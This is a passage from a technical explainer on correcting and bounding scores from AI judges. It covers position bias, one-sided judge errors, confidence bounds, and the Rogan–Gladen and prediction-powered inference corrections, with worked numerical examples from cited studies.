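It is hard to show that a real judge never rejects a good item. A labelled sample of 200 items, 7.5% of them bad, contains 185 good ones. Even if the judge rejects none of the 185, the 95% upper limit on its rate of wrong rejections is 1.6%. At that rate, if the judge rejects 25% of bad items (its specificity), a rejected item would have only a 56% probability of being bad. To raise that probability to 95%, the judge would have to assess about 2,800 good items without rejecting any.

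### Preferring the answer in the less favoured position

In pairwise comparison, a verdict goes against the bias when a judge that favours the first answer picks the second. The model from the first section shows what this implies. If the two answers are equally elaborate, the judge picks the first with probability

σ( q_first − q_second + k )

where q is quality and k is the position bias, which is positive for this judge. Suppose that, over many runs, the judge picks the second answer more than half the time. The total inside the brackets must then be negative, so

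q_second − q_first > k > 0

The second answer is therefore better by more than k. To conclude that it is better, the evaluator needs to know only the sign of k. The evaluator doesn't need a base rate either, because in this model the second answer can get a majority only if its quality is higher.

If the second answer is also longer and the judge favours length, that conclusion no longer follows. The verdict goes against one bias but in line with another, so the judge may have picked the second answer for its length.

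A single run is much weaker evidence, because the judge's choice is partly random. With Claude Opus 4.8's estimated k of 1.36, a judge picks the second of two equally good answers about 20% of the time, so one such pick is not very surprising. If the answers were equally good, the probability that the judge would pick the second in at least eight of ten independent runs is about 1 in 11,000.

The likelihood ratio of a single pick depends on how much the answers might differ in quality. Suppose one answer is better by 1 on the model's quality scale, and the evaluator wants to know which. The judge picks the second answer 41% of the time if the second is better, and 8.6% of the time if the first is better. A pick for the second answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.8, compared with 1.6 for a pick for the first. If the judge had no position bias, the ratio would be 2.7 for either pick.

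A stronger bias makes a contrary pick more informative, but with this quality gap the ratio can't exceed e², or about 7.4, however large k is. Contrary picks also become rarer. If k is 3, the ratio is 6.6, but the judge picks the second answer only 12% of the time even when that answer is better.

The argument also assumes that k is the same for every pair, but position bias can change direction between datasets, as GPT-4o-mini's did. Suppose a judge thought to favour the first answer picks the second, then again picks the one in second position after the evaluator swaps the two answers. On this pair, its bias must favour the second position, so its original verdict was in line with its bias.

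### When repeated verdicts add evidence

Running the judge again helps only if its errors vary from one run to the next. For the lenient judge of programming feedback, with 7.5% of items bad, three rejections in a row would have a likelihood ratio of 6.25³, or about 244, if each run erred independently. The item would then have a 95% probability of being bad. But if the judge wrongly rejects the same good items every time, the second and third rejections add no information, and the probability stays at 34%.

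Ten matching verdicts might be little better evidence than one if the judge repeats itself almost perfectly, as Qwen 3 8B did in the tests by Norman and colleagues. An evaluator can measure how much repetition helps by running the judge three times on each item in a labelled sample. The likelihood ratio of three rejections is the share of bad items that the judge rejects all three times, divided by the share of good items that it rejects all three times.

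### Choosing a biased source on purpose

A biased source might be worth seeking out if it can sometimes give conclusive evidence. In *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent*, Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz (2020) studied someone who can consult several sources to learn which of two outcomes is true. They held each source's average error rate fixed and varied how the errors were split between the two outcomes.

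Their theorem concerns the chance that the person reaches the wrong conclusion even after making the best use of all the reports. This chance follows a concave curve as one source's errors shift from one outcome to the other, so it is lowest when all of that source's errors fall on one outcome. The best choice is a set of sources that are all fully biased against the likelier outcome. Such sources always report the unlikely outcome when it is true, and sometimes when it is false. A single report of the likelier outcome is then conclusive, so the person should believe the unlikely outcome only if every source reports it.

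In their simulation, one outcome had a prior probability of 60%, and each of five sources was wrong 30% of the time on average. Fully biased sources made all their errors when the likelier outcome was true, so they were wrong in half of those cases. The person was wrong only if all five sources were, which happened with probability 0.6 × (1/2)⁵, or about 2%. With five unbiased sources, the person was wrong about 16.5% of the time. Most other mixtures of biases gave error rates of around 15%, so partial bias helped little.

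The direction of the bias also matters. If the five sources were fully biased towards the more likely outcome, they would be wrong in three-quarters of the cases where the less likely one was true. The person's error would then be 0.4 × (3/4)⁵, or 9.5%. That is lower than with unbiased sources but much higher than 2%.

Under the theorem, whether a strict or a lenient AI judge is better depends on the share of answers that are good. When most are good, a strict judge that rejects every bad answer and some good ones is better. A lenient judge is better when most answers are bad, as on a task that chatbots usually fail, but only if it approves every good answer. The theorem therefore doesn't support using a lenient judge on the programming feedback, where 92.5% of the items were good.

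This differs from the example of the leader, who gained from an adviser biased towards the likelier outcome, because the two comparisons hold different things fixed. The leader's two advisers had equally good evidence, and the favourable one was right more often overall because most policies were good. Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz instead compare sources with the same average error rate, and their formula then shows no gain from bias when there is only one source. In the simulation, a single source would leave the person with a 30% chance of error whether it was biased or not.

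The advantage grows quickly with more sources. In the long run, each extra source multiplies the ratio between the unbiased and fully biased error rates by √(4p²(1/r − 1)), where p is the prior probability of the more likely outcome and r is the average error rate. This factor is about 1.8 in the simulation.

The theorem assumes that the person knows the prior probability and the error rates, that no source is wrong more than half the time, and that unanimous false reports are rarer than the unlikely outcome. It also assumes that the sources err independently, which may be the hardest condition for AI judges to meet. If all five sources always made the same mistakes, the final error would be 30% instead of 2%.

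Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment used three virtual advisers that were each right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often. The advisers differed only in how their agreement varied with a participant's confidence when the participant's first answer was right. The "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of confident correct answers and 60% of unsure correct ones. The "anti-bias" adviser agreed with 60% of the confident ones and 80% of the unsure ones, and the unbiased adviser agreed with 70% regardless of confidence.

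The researchers simulated how much an ideal Bayesian observer would learn from each adviser. On their measure of information, the anti-bias adviser scored 15.78, only about 7% more than the unbiased one at 14.74, and the bias-sharing one scored 14.63. The anti-bias adviser did best because it tended to confirm correct answers when the participant was unsure, which is when confirmation is most useful. The labels also describe how an adviser's opinions relate to the participant's confidence, so the result supports consulting a judge with a fixed leaning less strongly than the name "anti-bias" suggests.

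Their first experiment shows more clearly that a source with a known pattern of errors can be more useful than a more accurate one. One adviser was right 80% of the time and another 60%. Both were always right when they sounded sure, which was half the time. When unsure, the first was right 60% of the time and the second 20%. A listener who knew these patterns could reverse the second adviser's unsure opinions and be right 90% of the time overall, compared with 80% by following the first adviser.

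People did not always recognise the most informative adviser. In the third experiment, participants who learned whether their final answers were right gave the anti-bias adviser the highest trust ratings. Those without feedback rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, but its lead over the anti-bias adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

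## When does a known direction make a judge's overall score a bound?

A judge's raw score is a bound on the true rate if the judge makes no false positives or no false negatives. Most AI judges make both, so knowing which is more common isn't enough. The evaluator also needs limits on the two error rates, or at least on their ratio.

### Judges that make only one kind of mistake

The raw-score formula from the first section proves both bounds:

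raw score = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

A judge that never rejects a good item has a sensitivity of 1, so its raw score is the true rate of good items plus the share of all items that are bad but accepted. That share can't be negative, so the raw score is an upper bound on the true rate.

A judge that never approves a bad item has a specificity of 1, so the second term is zero. The raw score is then the true rate times the sensitivity. Since the sensitivity is at most 1, the raw score is a lower bound on the true rate.

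Each bound covers one side only. An upper bound of 70%, for example, doesn't rule out a true rate of 0.

Rule-based programs that check maths answers almost never approve a wrong answer. They compare a final answer with a reference answer by fixed rules, so they may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on answers from a strong open model, using GPT-4o's labels as the truth. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but the share of right answers they accepted fell to 78% on a hard maths dataset. On general science questions, one program accepted only 47% of the right answers. The programs' scores are therefore nearly lower bounds on the true rate, but they can be far below it. The gap also tends to grow as models improve, because the programs miss more of the right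 answers to problems that only strong models can solve.

Whether a judge's errors are strictly one-sided can depend on the items. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. But another checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A labelled sample with only correct answers below 10,000 would not have revealed that fault.

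A judge's raw score can still give a lower bound on the true rate when a few of its approvals are wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that if at least a certain share of the approved items are good, the true rate is at least that share times the raw score. If the raw score is 60% and at least 99% of approvals are correct, the true rate is at least 59.4%.

The 99% has to hold for the items being judged, though, and it falls when few of them are good. Suppose a checker recognises 86% of right answers, and 99% of its approvals are correct on a test where 80% of the answers are right. That means it accepts about 3.5% of wrong answers. On a harder test where only 5% of the answers are right, a checker with the same error rates would approve 7.6% of all answers (its raw score), and just 57% of those approvals would be correct. An evaluator who still assumed 99% would conclude that at least 7.5% of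 the answers are right, when only 5% are.

### Why a lenient judge's score can be too low

Lee and colleagues describe a judge that approves 30% of bad items and rejects 10% of good ones. It is lenient on the whole, but its raw score is not always too high:

| True rate | Raw score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 22 points too high |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points too high |
| 75% | 75% | none |
| 90% | 84% | 6 points too low |
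| 100% | 90% | 10 points too low |

When most items are good, the judge has many chances to reject wrongly and few to approve wrongly. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when

(1 − true rate) × wrong-approval rate = true rate × wrong-rejection rate

Here the wrong-approval rate is the share of bad items that the judge approves, and the wrong-rejection rate is the share of good items that it rejects. Solving for the true rate gives the crossing point:

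crossing point = wrong-approval rate / (wrong-approval rate + wrong-rejection rate)

This judge's crossing point is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Other graders' crossing points vary widely. The last three rows of the table come from the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected.

| Grader | Bad items approved | Good items rejected | Raw score is too high if the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge of programming feedback | 75% | 4% | 95% |
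| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same feedback | 46.5% | 16.2% | 74% |
| Language-model checker on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 67% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 5% |
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | (never too high) |

Running both MATH-500 checkers, one strict and one lenient, may not bracket the true score. If 80% of a chatbot's answers were right, the rule-based checker would give a score of 72% and the language-model checker 74%, both too low.

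The crossing point also shows which way a particular score is wrong. Substituting it into the raw-score formula gives

raw score − crossing point = J × (true rate − crossing point)

where J is Youden's J. If J is positive, the raw score lies on the same side of the crossing point as the true rate, only closer to it. A raw score below the crossing point is therefore an upper bound on the true rate, and one above it is a lower bound. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 81% on the programming feedback was above its crossing point of 74%, so the true rate had to be higher than 81%. It was 92.5%.

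This argument requires only the ratio of the two error rates. If the wrong-approval rate is at least three times the wrong-rejection rate, the crossing point is at least 75%, and any raw score below 75% is an upper bound. If the ratio is at least nine, the same holds for any score below 90%. A known direction can't establish more than this by itself, and the argument fails for the high scores that developers usually hope to report.

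The ratio has to compare error rates, not numbers of mistakes. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes on the programming feedback were wrong rejections, even though its wrong-approval rate was almost three times its wrong-rejection rate. If most of a judge's mistakes are wrong approvals on one mix of good and bad items, that may not be true on another mix.

### When the thing counted is rare

When the base rate is very low, a tiny error rate can produce a large error in the score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of each day's views goes to content that breaks a given policy. A language model labels a daily sample, and the raw-score formula applies with "violating" replacing "good" and "flags" replacing "approves".

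Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content. Out of a million views, 1,000 are of violating content, and the model flags 900 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 views of acceptable content. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flags are false.

This model overstates any violation rate below its crossing point of about 1%, even though most people would consider it lenient. It misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable content, so its miss rate is 100 times its false alarm rate.

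Missing 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by at most a tenth of the true rate, but false alarms have no such limit. If the true rate were 0.01%, the same model would report about eleven times that rate. This is why Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. When the measured rate jumps, they have the model label the same items again and send the most influential flagged items to experts before accepting the rise as real.

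An upper bound is still fairly easy to get. If the model catches at least 90% of violations, the true rate is at most 0.19% / 0.9, or 0.21%. A lower bound above zero requires proof that the false-alarm rate is below 0.19%. Even with no false alarms, a labelled sample would need about 1,600 acceptable items to bring the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 0.19%. A model with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would probably make one or two mistakes on that many items, so the evaluator would need a larger sample.

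The limits must also match the quantity being measured. Pinterest counts views, so mistakes on widely seen images matter more. An error rate that counts every image equally could therefore give a wrong bound. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the items for human checking the same way as the daily sample and weighting them by views.

### What limits on the error rates prove

Chen and colleagues set out exactly how much an evaluator must assume. As the first section explained, assuming that a judge approves good items at least as often as bad ones isn't enough, because a judge that approves both equally often fits any true rate from 0 to 1. Requiring the judge to approve good items strictly more often doesn't help, because the difference could be as small as we like.

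Asking the judge several times or adding more judges doesn't help either. The same argument applies, because any pattern of verdicts could be equally common among good and bad items. Collecting more data doesn't help. Chen and colleagues show that a 95% confidence interval that is valid under this assumption must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples.

An assumed ratio of error rates is stronger because it can rule out such an uninformative judge. If the raw score is 81%, a judge that approves good and bad items equally often has a wrong-approval rate of 81% and a wrong-rejection rate of 19%, a ratio of 4.3. If the evaluator knows that the ratio is at least 5, this judge is impossible and the raw score is an upper bound. Chen and colleagues list this kind of assumption as optional and advise reporting it as a sensitivity analysis unless independent evidence supports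 it.

Their main result uses a separate limit on each error rate. Let w be the raw score, and suppose the judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b.

For the upper bound, the approved items include at least a fraction a of the good ones. Even if the judge approved nothing else, the raw score would be at least a times the true rate:

w ≥ a × true rate, so true rate ≤ w / a

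For the lower bound, the judge approves at most all of the good items and a fraction 1 − b of the bad ones:

w ≤ true rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − b) = 1 − b + b × true rate

so true rate ≥ (w + b − 1) / b

The evaluator replaces a negative lower bound with 0 and an upper bound above 1 with 1. If the judge never rejects a good item, a is 1 and the upper bound equals w. If b is 1, the lower bound equals w. An evaluator who knows only one of the two limits gets only the corresponding bound.

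The true rate is at the upper end of the range if the judge misses as many good items as the limit allows and approves no bad ones. It is at the lower end if the judge approves every good item and as many bad ones as the limit allows. For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues prove that each true rate in between is consistent with some permitted judge, so narrowing the range requires further assumptions.

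The range is useful only if the judge is fairly accurate. If a and b are equal, the range's width before any cut-off is (1 − a) / a, whatever the raw score. Limits of 90% give a range 11 points wide, limits of 80% give 25 points, and limits of 70% give 43.

The evaluator also can't tell from the range whether the limits are wrong. The raw score lies inside the range for any choice of a and b, because a perfect judge would satisfy both limits.

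### GPT-4 and toxic responses

Chen and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 responses that experts had labelled toxic or not toxic. "Positive" here means toxic, so sensitivity is the share of toxic responses that the judge, GPT-4, flags. The experts labelled 65.0% of the responses toxic, while GPT-4 flagged 56.2%.

GPT-4's measured sensitivity was 79.5% and its specificity 87.1%. Using these as the limits gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7%. But both figures are estimates, so the researchers replaced them with cautious lower confidence limits of 75.5% and 82.3%:

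lower bound = (0.562 + 0.823 − 1) / 0.823 = 0.468

upper bound = 0.562 / 0.755 = 0.744

The true rate of 65.0% lies inside the cautious range, which is 28 points wide instead of 21. The cautious ranges were much wider for weaker judges, at 35.1% to 78.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 10.5% to 90.6% for Claude 2, which caught only about a third of the toxic responses.

The example illustrates the method but is a weak test of it, because the limits and the flagged share come from the same 1,000 responses. Chen and colleagues say a fully honest analysis would estimate them on separate samples.

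Their range doesn't use the direction of GPT-4's errors, which would narrow it. GPT-4 missed 20.5% of toxic responses and wrongly flagged 12.9% of the others, a difference of about three standard errors. If the true miss rate is at least as high as the true false-alarm rate, the crossing point is at most 50%. The flagged share of 56.2% is above that, so it is a lower bound, and the range shrinks to between 56.2% and 74.4%. Knowing the direction narrows the range by about a third, but only because the evaluator also has a limit on the sensitivity.

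Graded scores can also tighten the range. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues asked a judge the same yes-or-no question five times per item and scored each item by its share of "yes" answers. The average score was 0.568. If the judge's average accuracy is at least 70% on good items and at least 70% on bad items, the formulas above put the share of good items between 38.3% and 81.2%.

The full distribution of scores rules out the top of that range. If 81.2% of the items were good, they would have to contribute at least 0.7 × 0.812 = 0.568 to the average score, but the highest-scoring 81.2% contribute only 0.554. Similar reasoning raises the lower end, so the range narrows to between 47.9% and 78.4%, which contains the true rate of 65%. This calculation requires sorting the individual scores, so an evaluator can't do it with only the average.

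Limits measured on one kind of work may also fail on another. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an analysis of three judges that checked whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes in the shortest third of the runs, but only 18–48% in the longest runs.

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its long tasks, and the judge has a sensitivity of 18% and never approves a failure. The raw score is 9%. An evaluator who assumed the 84% sensitivity from the short runs would conclude that the agent succeeds at most 11% of the time.

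### Older work on misclassified data

Economists and statisticians developed this kind of reasoning for surveys and medical data before anyone applied it to AI judges. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, writes the observed shares as linear equations in the true shares, with the error probabilities as coefficients. Anything the analyst knows about the errors restricts those probabilities, and the method finds every set of true shares consistent with the equations and restrictions. She used it to study which types of pension plan people had. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) combined this approach with one for missing data to bound a poverty rate.

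*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) shows how a computer can find such bounds without a new derivation for every set of assumptions. Pass-or-fail verdicts involve four unknowns: the shares of all items that are good and approved, good and rejected, bad and approved, and bad and rejected. None can be negative, they add up to one, and the two approved shares add up to the raw score. Each assumption about the judge adds another linear equation or inequality. Linear programming, a standard technique, then finds the lowest and highest true rates that satisfy them all.

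One assumption is that the judge's errors go in one direction only. If a judge never rejects a good item, the share of items that are both good and rejected is zero. The assumption also works for graded scales. If a judge never scores an item below its true score, its average score is an upper bound on the true average.

Another assumption is a cap on the judge's total share of mistakes. If a judge is wrong on at most 10% of the items, its raw score can be off by at most 10 points, so a score of 81% puts the true rate between 71% and 91%. If the judge also never rejects a good item, the range is 71% to 81%. The cap must hold for the items being graded, since a judge's overall accuracy changes with the mix of good and bad items.

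Finkelstein and colleagues also obtain bounds by splitting the items into groups. Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer, and it accepts 85% of algebra answers and 35% of geometry answers, with equal numbers of each. Its overall score of 60% is a lower bound on the true rate. Its sensitivity on algebra must be at least 85%, or it couldn't have accepted that many algebra answers. If its sensitivity is the same on geometry, the overall true rate is at most 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%.

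This needs no human labels, but it depends heavily on sensitivity being the same in both groups. If the checker recognises only half of the right geometry answers, then 70% of the geometry answers are right and the overall true rate is at least 77.5%, well above the supposed upper bound. The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested recognised very different shares of right answers on different datasets, so an evaluator shouldn't assume equal sensitivity.

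A bound on the judged items may not hold for the unjudged ones. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) addresses this problem for early COVID-19 testing by combining limits on the test's accuracy with limits on how far testing targeted infected people. An evaluator who sends only some of a chatbot's answers to a judge needs a similar assumption about the rest, unless the selection was random.

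Finkelstein and colleagues argue that bounds based on credible assumptions are better than an exact answer based on doubtful ones. The next section covers when a labelled sample can support a single estimate.

### How to word a bound

A bound is guaranteed only if its condition holds, so an evaluator should state both in the same sentence. For the toxicity data, an evaluator could write, "At most 74% of these responses are toxic, provided that GPT-4 catches at least 75.5% of toxic responses." The evaluator should also state where the 75.5% came from, which model and prompt it applies to, and whether the labelled items resemble the ones being judged.

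The claim "The judge is lenient, so at most 81% of the answers are good" does not include such a condition. It would be justified if the judge never rejected a good answer, or if its wrong-approval rate were at least 4.3 times its wrong-rejection rate. An evaluator who can show neither should report the raw score and say that it could be too high or too low.

A claim about a larger pool of items must also allow for sampling error. If the 1,000 responses were a random sample, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share GPT-4 would flag in the whole pool is about 59%. Dividing that limit by 0.755 gives an upper bound of 78%, up from 74%.

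The midpoint of the range isn't an estimate of the true rate. When Ameur and colleagues ranked systems by the midpoints of their ranges in a simulation, they never got the correct order in 1,000 attempts.

Safety claims often need only a one-sided bound. *Noisy but Valid* provides a test for the claim that a system's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25%, and the judge is estimated to flag 80% of failures and 10% of good answers. At those rates, a system exactly at the threshold would have 27.5% of its answers flagged. To support the claim, the flagged share has to be clearly lower than 27.5%, because the judge's error rates are only estimates.

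With 10,000 judged answers and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, a system passes the test only if the judge flags less than about 22% of its answers. This cutoff keeps the chance of passing a system with a failure rate of 25% or more to roughly 5%. Almost all of the safety margin comes from the small number of human labels. If a system passes, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 25% of its answers fail. A system that doesn't pass may still have a failure rate below 25%, so the evaluator should report the test as inconclusive rather than call the system unsafe.

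## How is a judge's score corrected with a sample of human labels?

A labelled sample lets an evaluator replace the ranges of the previous section with a single estimate. Evaluators mostly use one of two methods. The Rogan–Gladen correction calculates the judge's error rates from the labels, then uses them to estimate the true score from the raw one. Prediction-powered inference starts with an estimate from the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on a much larger, unlabelled test set. If the labelled answers are a random sample from the same pool as the test set, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice. With a very lenient judge, however, neither method improves much on the human labels alone.

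### Working backwards from the raw score

Rogan and Gladen published their formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is the correction given in the first section:

true rate = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J

A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, like those in the programming-feedback study, can give raw scores only from 75%, for a system with no good answers, to 96%, for a perfect one. J is the width of that range, 21 points. If the judge's raw score is 94.4%, it is 19.4 points above the bottom of the range, so the true rate is 19.4 / 21, or about 92%.

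If the sensitivity is really 98%, the range widens to 23 points, and 19.4 / 23 gives a true rate of 84%. The two-point change in sensitivity therefore moves the estimated true rate by eight points.

If the evaluator instead assumes a sensitivity of 94%, the formula gives 102%, which is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such results mean the assumed error rates are incompatible with the raw score. A judge that approves 94% of good answers and a smaller share of bad ones can't approve 94.4% overall. The evaluator can tell that something is wrong from an impossible result, but not from the figure of 84%.

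The specificity matters less in this example because few answers are bad. Raising it from 25% to 30% moves the estimate only from 92% to 94%.

### Why a low J makes the correction unreliable

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides every error by J, so when J is 0.21, a one-point chance error in the raw score becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimate. Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity grow in the same way. Since variance measures squared error, it grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples the variance if everything else stays the same.

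Rogan and Gladen's variance formula shows where the errors come from:

variance = [ A + B + C ] / J²

A = raw score × (1 − raw score) / n

B = (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁

C = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀

Here n is the number of answers in the test set, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the labelled sample. A is the chance error from the test set, and B and C are the chance errors from the labelled sample.

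Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers, of which 92.5% are good, and people label another 200, of which 185 are good and 15 bad. The standard error of the corrected figure is 7.6 points. The raw score is only 1.9 points too high, so the correction will probably make the estimate less accurate. Fiedler reports that Greiner, in 2003 work on disease testing, showed that a corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. In this example, the evaluator would need about 4,400 labels for the corrected figure to be as accurate on average as the raw score.

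The raw score does well here because the true rate happens to be close to the judge's crossing point of 95%, so it isn't a safe choice in general. If only 60% of the answers were good, the same judge would give a raw score of 88%, which is 28 points too high. The corrected figure would have a standard error of about 11 points, which is large but much smaller than the raw score's error.

Even when a test has a high J, the correction can be unreliable if the condition being counted is rare. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly gave a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people, so its J was 0.91. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the change comes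 from a single false positive among the 32 uninfected people. With no false positives, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1%.

The correction is of little use if J might be zero. When Fiedler had Mistral Large judge Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions, the judge's J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J with its interval and to treat all estimates with more caution when J is low.

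### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose people label 200 answers and find 184 good, or 92%. The judge approves 190 of the same answers, or 95%, so its approval rate is three points too high on this sample. The judge approves 94.4% of the test set. Subtracting the three points gives an estimate that 91.4% of the test set is good.

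The same calculation can start from the human figure of 92%. The judge's approval rate was 0.6 points lower on the test set than on the labelled sample, which suggests that the test set's answers are slightly worse. Subtracting 0.6 points from 92% gives 91.4%, as before.

But a lenient judge's approval rate is only weakly related to quality, so a fall of 0.6 points in approvals probably means a smaller fall in the share of good answers. A refined version called PPI++ therefore multiplies the difference by a weight, λ:

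estimate = human average on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's average on the test set − judge's average on the labelled sample)

This is the plain method when λ is 1, and it ignores the judge when λ is 0. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For pass-or-fail verdicts and a large test set, that λ is roughly the share of approved answers that are good minus the share of rejected answers that are good. Suppose 177 of the 190 approved answers are good (93%) and 7 of the 10 rejected ones are (70%). Then λ is about 0.23 and the estimate is 91.9%.

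The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 88.0% from the same data, but it is much more sensitive to single verdicts than PPI++. The judge rejected 3 of the 16 bad answers. If it had rejected a fourth, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have risen to 91.5%, while the PPI++ estimate would have changed by only about 0.1 points.

### Choosing between the two corrections

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods when the labelled answers are a random sample from the same pool as the test set. They proved that in large samples PPI++ has the smallest possible variance for pass-or-fail verdicts. Plain prediction-powered inference has the next smallest, and Rogan–Gladen has the largest unless the judge is perfect. One reason is that Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, even though the share of labelled answers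 that are good is already an estimate of the true rate.

The table applies their variance formulas to two judges, each with 200 human labels and 10,000 other verdicts. The lenient judge is the one from the examples above, and 92.5% of the answers it grades are good. The accurate judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and 60% of the answers it grades are good. Each figure is the half-width of a 95% interval, before any cut-off at 100%.

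| Method | Lenient judge | Accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.7 points | 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 4.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 14.9 points | 4.3 points |

With the accurate judge, every correction is clearly better than using the human labels alone. With the lenient judge, PPI++ is only slightly better than using the human labels alone, and the other two methods are worse.

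Chen, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. When a judge was right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They also used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three rival models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they treated a random tenth as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide for PPI++, 35–44 for the plain method and 76–96 for Rogan–Gladen, which therefore ruled out few possible win rates. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval at most about 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added no precision, even with PPI++.

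Another option is maximum likelihood, which estimates the true rate and error rates by finding the values that best fit all the data. Chen, Lu and colleagues show that in large samples it is as precise as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained version.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the test set. This often happens because evaluators label a sample once and keep using it, or pick extra bad answers to study the judge's mistakes. The formula requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference needs the judge's average error to be the same, which usually changes with the share of good answers.

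Lee and colleagues show the resulting bias in a simulation with a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If half of the test answers are good but only a quarter of the labelled ones are, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50% with very large samples. The plain prediction-powered estimate is 40%, and PPI++ gives 32% because it relies more on the unrepresentative average of the human labels. A lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* accordingly describes the prediction-powered approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget.

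The Rogan–Gladen correction can still fail if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled sample and the test answers, for example because the test answers are longer and the judge is more lenient towards long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and then combining the results. This requires enough labelled good and bad answers in each group.

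Both methods extend to graded scores. For Rogan–Gladen, the evaluator replaces the two error rates with a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to answers of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades on a six-point scale. Of 1,000 items, 250 had a true grade of "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to 312 on average, and the correction with 200 labels reduced the figure to 265.

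The table has 36 entries, so rare grades may have too few labels for a stable result. Prediction-powered inference avoids the table because it works with average scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that PPI++ remains valid when human scores don't rise in a straight line with the judge's scores, but that fitting the curve gives narrower intervals.

### Intervals that include both samples

An interval around a corrected score has to account for uncertainty from both the test set and the labelled sample. For the lenient judge, an interval that accounted only for uncertainty from the 10,000 test answers would extend about 2 points on each side of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Including the labelled sample's uncertainty widens this to about 15 points, because only 15 of the 200 labelled answers are bad. Grading more answers with the judge would barely narrow the interval, which would still extend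 14.7 points on each side with an unlimited test set.

Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel devised in 2014 for disease surveys. It follows the variance formula above with small adjustments, such as adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind each error rate, so that a judge that makes no mistakes in a small sample doesn't appear perfect. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

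Lee and colleagues also tested the method on the win rates of six models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18–27 points wide on average, which is too wide to detect a small difference.

Fiedler uses the bootstrap instead. The evaluator draws new test sets and labelled samples at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate each time. The spread of these estimates gives the interval. Redrawing only the test set would leave out the uncertainty from the labels.

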